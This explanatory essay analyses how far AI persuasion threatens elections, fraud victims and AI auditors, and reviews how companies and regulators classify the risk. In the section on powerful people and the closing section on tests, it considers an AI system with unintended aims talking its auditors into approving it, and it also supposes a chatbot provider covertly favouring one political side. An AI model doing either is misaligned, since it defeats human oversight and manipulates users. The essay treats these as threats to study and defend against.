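5. An advantage: opponents must not cancel the effect with their own persuasion.

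As a formula:

net effect = people contacted × share who converse × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts − what opponents achieve.

Because the first four terms multiply, doubling an AI's persuasiveness adds no more than doubling the share of people who talk to it. If almost nobody talks to it, doubling either one adds little.

Research since 2025 has mostly strengthened the third link. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in matches against debaters and laypeople, 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders. AI can also get people to sign petitions and give away small sums, but no trial has shown that a language model's conversations raise turnout.

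The other links look weaker. AI conversations are cheap to run, but it is hard to get people to start them, and most of their effect on opinions disappears within months. The fifth link is largely untested, because in the main experiments each person heard from only one persuader on an issue, with no reply from the other side.

### Four threats with different weak links

| Threat | Whom the persuader must reach | How long the effect must last | What works against it |
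|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a general election | A large share of voters | Days or weeks | Party loyalty, news, rival campaigns |
| Getting supporters to act, or keeping opponents from voting | Many people on one side | Hours or days | Forgetting, inconvenience, corrections |
| Fraud | A few victims among many people contacted | Until the victim pays | Banks, relatives, spam filters |
| Influencing powerful people | A handful of people | Until they decide | Colleagues and independent checks |

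Suppose five million people vote in a state's general election and one candidate leads by 1 percentage point, or 50,000 votes. The other side has to convert half that many voters, or 25,000. The table shows how many conversations that would take if the effect lasted until election day and the leading side did nothing.

| Effect of a conversation on vote choice | Share of voters who must have one | People to text, if 1.8% converse |
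|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points (human contact late in an American general election) | 83% | 230 million |
| 1.4 points (American chatbots in 2024, right after the chat) | 36% | 99 million |
| 5 points | 10% | 28 million |

None of these is possible by text in a state with five million voters. Texting all of them would produce about 90,000 conversations, and more than one in four of those conversations would have to change a vote. The main limit is reach, which a more persuasive model can't fix. In a race decided by a tenth of that margin, a campaign with a 5-point effect would need to text only 2.8 million people. AI could tip a near tie, but so could many ordinary campaign methods.

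A group trying to turn out its own supporters has less trouble reaching them, because many have given it their contact details and may be glad to talk. AI chats also seem more likely to move supporters to act, since the petition chats worked mainly on people who already agreed. The main weakness is that the effect may fade before election day, because a supporter who agrees to vote may not have to do so until days later.

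Discouraging opponents from voting is harder to assess. Opponents have little reason to talk to the other side's chatbot, and in the American experiment the opposing candidate's chatbot had no clear effect on voting intentions. A lie about when or how to vote can work without a conversation, so a chatbot adds little to it. Assessing that threat would require estimating how many people the lie reaches and how quickly election officials can correct it.

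Fraud can be profitable at a success rate too low to matter in most elections. If one person in 10,000 does what the caller wants, contacting a million people yields 100 votes or 100 victims. A hundred votes rarely change a result, but 100 victims who lose $1,000 each lose $100,000 in total. Reach affects the fraudster's costs, but the fraudster doesn't need to win over a minimum share of the population.

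Fraud has also depended on people to do the talking, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI could remove this limit. The International AI Safety Report 2026 documents criminals' growing use of AI for scams, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether AI could talk people out of their savings. In the donation trial, AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something than the canvassers did, and its donors also gave more. But they were giving from a £1 bonus to a real charity. Fraud is probably most likely to fail at the payment step, where a bank or relative may stop it. Assessing the threat requires the success rate per attempt, the average loss, and how much AI adds to what human scammers already achieve.

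**A few powerful people.** Hackenburg and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with aims its developers did not intend could influence the people who audit it. Reach hardly matters in this case, because auditors read the system's output and may question it for hours. The uncertainty is how much it would influence someone who is paid to be skeptical and can check its claims.

The existing evidence is only indirect. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge seems to help only a little. More worryingly, people could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that the persuader had lied was just 0.05. But these were survey participants discussing subjects like pensions, and they had no reason to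 expect deception and no tests to run. Auditors should do better, but how much better is unknown.

Independent checks matter more in this case than in the others. If an AI has a 20% chance of talking one reviewer into a bad approval, it has a 4% chance with two independent reviewers who must both approve, and a 0.8% chance with three. But if the same argument works on all of them, the risk could stay close to 20%. An assessor should therefore estimate how likely reviewers are to make the same mistake, as well as how persuasive the AI is.

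Ministers and executives are harder to reach than auditors, and they have advisers they know. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the audience already trusts.

### How institutions have classified the risk

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the most serious risks from its models. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework, which set out how the company would test for dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The framework graded each risk from "low" to "critical".

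By April 2025, recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That grade is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues object that the assessment of OpenAI's o1 relied mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, not on whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company said it would track risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It considered persuasion a problem that its usage rules and society as a whole should address. Those rules already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views.

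OpenAI dropped persuasion even from its list of subjects for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that much of the response has to come from society but thinks this doesn't excuse OpenAI from studying the danger.

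Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction by adding "harmful manipulation" to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe, large-scale harm.

Google DeepMind is still unsure how to assess this risk. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, calls the threshold "exploratory" and says it may change substantially. The framework recommends only its lowest security level for models that reach the threshold, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

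OpenAI and Google DeepMind made different decisions for partly similar reasons. Both doubt that persuasion causes sudden harm that nobody can contain. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't belong in a framework for the most severe risks, while Google DeepMind kept it in its framework with lighter protection. Their reasoning fits elections better than audits. Voters and journalists have time to respond to a manipulative campaign, but an auditor's mistaken approval could release a dangerous system before anyone notices.

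The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, defines harmful manipulation as distorting behavior or beliefs by targeting either large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks, including manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios for how each risk could occur in the real world. The code also covers harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights, so a company can't dismiss the risk of manipulation just because the harm would be gradual.

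The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which reviews research for governments, found limited evidence that malicious actors were using AI to manipulate people or that internet users were widely sharing manipulative AI content, according to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026). The petition experiments and the comparisons with canvassers came later. They strengthen the case that AI can persuade people who talk with it, but they did not measure how widely manipulative content spreads.

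Hackenburg and colleagues write that covert influence operations now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. This shows that some actors are willing to try, but not that they succeed.

### Will exposure remain the constraint?

Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers pay too much attention to how persuasive messages are. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. So a message that is three times as persuasive as average has less total effect than an average one that reaches a hundred times as many people.

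In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if they use AI widely. They think AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably on a large scale. The political scientist Ethan Porter told Smithsonian Magazine that it will be very hard even to get people to engage with persuasive chatbots outside experiments.

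The main objection is that people already talk to chatbots, so nobody would need to text them or buy ads to start a conversation. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users of the leading chatbots in March 2025, and expect the danger to grow as more people use chatbots and come to trust them. Hackenburg and colleagues write that hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

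Daily chatbot use has not yet removed the constraint, because people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. Chatbots get about 650,000 political questions a week, according to the Orchestra estimate. Even if every question came from a different American voter, ten weeks of questions would cover fewer than one in twenty presidential-election voters. This is probably also why the eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot found almost no effect.

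The constraint is weakest for the companies that run the chatbots. Suppose one of them had 50 million American users and secretly favored one side of an issue. If it moved opinion by 1 point, as in the eight-week experiment, it would change about 500,000 people's minds without paying for access. Chatbots have moved candidate preferences only about a seventh as much as policy opinions, which suggests the company could change roughly 70,000 votes. Spread across the country, those votes would decide only an extremely close election, and the true effect may be zero, but the company could continue its efforts for years.

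Tappin's argument therefore supports the concern about suppliers. If exposure matters most, the firms that reach the most people deserve the most scrutiny. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that even when both sides have equally good AI, the companies that build the models could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will defend. GPT-4o's uneven performance in the spoken debates about feminism suggests that a model could tilt the result without anyone intending it.

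Nyhan and colleagues see a similar danger from governments, although they are skeptical about mass persuasion. They expect AI's largest political effects to come partly from states that control its development and could build their preferred narratives into the technology. They also expect AI to help weaker actors produce content and monitor people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also describe possible benefits. Cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one, and conversations full of facts could leave people better informed if the facts are true. The net effect depends on what AI replaces, since much human political advocacy is selective or misleading too.

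Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* treats loss of trust as a greater concern than persuasion. If people believe politicians are using AI to manipulate elections, they may lose faith in the results even if the manipulation barely works. The five-link model doesn't capture this harm, because it can occur even if no AI conversation persuades anyone.

### Which defenses address which links

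**Sender authentication** limits access. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms and networks to verify their users more strictly as AI improves. American phone companies already attach digital signatures to many calls to show whether the caller has a right to the displayed number.

These signatures are only as reliable as the company that issues them. Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, gave them the highest level of verification even though the displayed number belonged to someone else. It later paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission. Better authentication would help against impersonators and fraudsters, but it would not stop persuasion by a campaign that identifies itself honestly, a chatbot provider or an AI system talking to its own auditors.

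**Consent rules** also limit access. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that, under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, voice agents generally need consent to call cell phones. Political groups are not exempt. This probably limits mass persuasion more than any label, because most strangers have not consented. But a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, allows trial courts to interpret the Act for themselves, so they may not all follow the Commission's ruling.

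**Disclosure laws** aim to ensure that people know what they are dealing with, without restricting access. Since 2019, California has prohibited misleading people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to influence their vote. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.

Labels have done little to reduce AI's effect on opinions, so disclosure would have to work mainly by making people less willing to talk or to trust a request. The evidence on willingness to talk is mixed. Many customers in the Chinese sales trial hung up, but in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, AI outreach did not clearly make people less willing to take part in the conversation, though it did make them more inclined to avoid the campaign in future.

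Warnings about a chatbot's persuasive aim work better than AI labels, so a law aimed at persuasion should require both. Fraudsters will ignore both requirements. Disclosure doesn't help auditors, who already know they are dealing with AI.

**Better tests** could show which links are getting stronger. Google DeepMind's newer tests improve on ratings of how persuasive a message seems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers record people's views, randomly assign them to an AI conversation or a comparison group, and then measure their views again, along with what they do when real stakes are involved (Google DeepMind, 2026). They also measure how often the model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not these work.

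Such tests start with people who have agreed to take part, so they can't measure reach. To assess election risk, a company would also need to know what share of ordinary people respond to unsolicited AI contact and how much of the effect remains after a week. Chatbot providers could add information that outsiders lack, such as how many of their users discuss an election and whether their models argue equally well for each side. Independent researchers should be able to check this information, since the provider may be the source of the risk.

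Audits need a different test, with auditors as the participants. Researchers could plant known faults in an AI system and randomly vary whether it argues for its own approval. The main outcome would be how many faults the auditors miss. A second comparison could limit the system to short, slow replies, a restriction that reduced AI's effect on opinions by about 30% in the matches with debaters. If auditors caught more faults under this restriction, limiting how much the system can say would be an easy safeguard to add.
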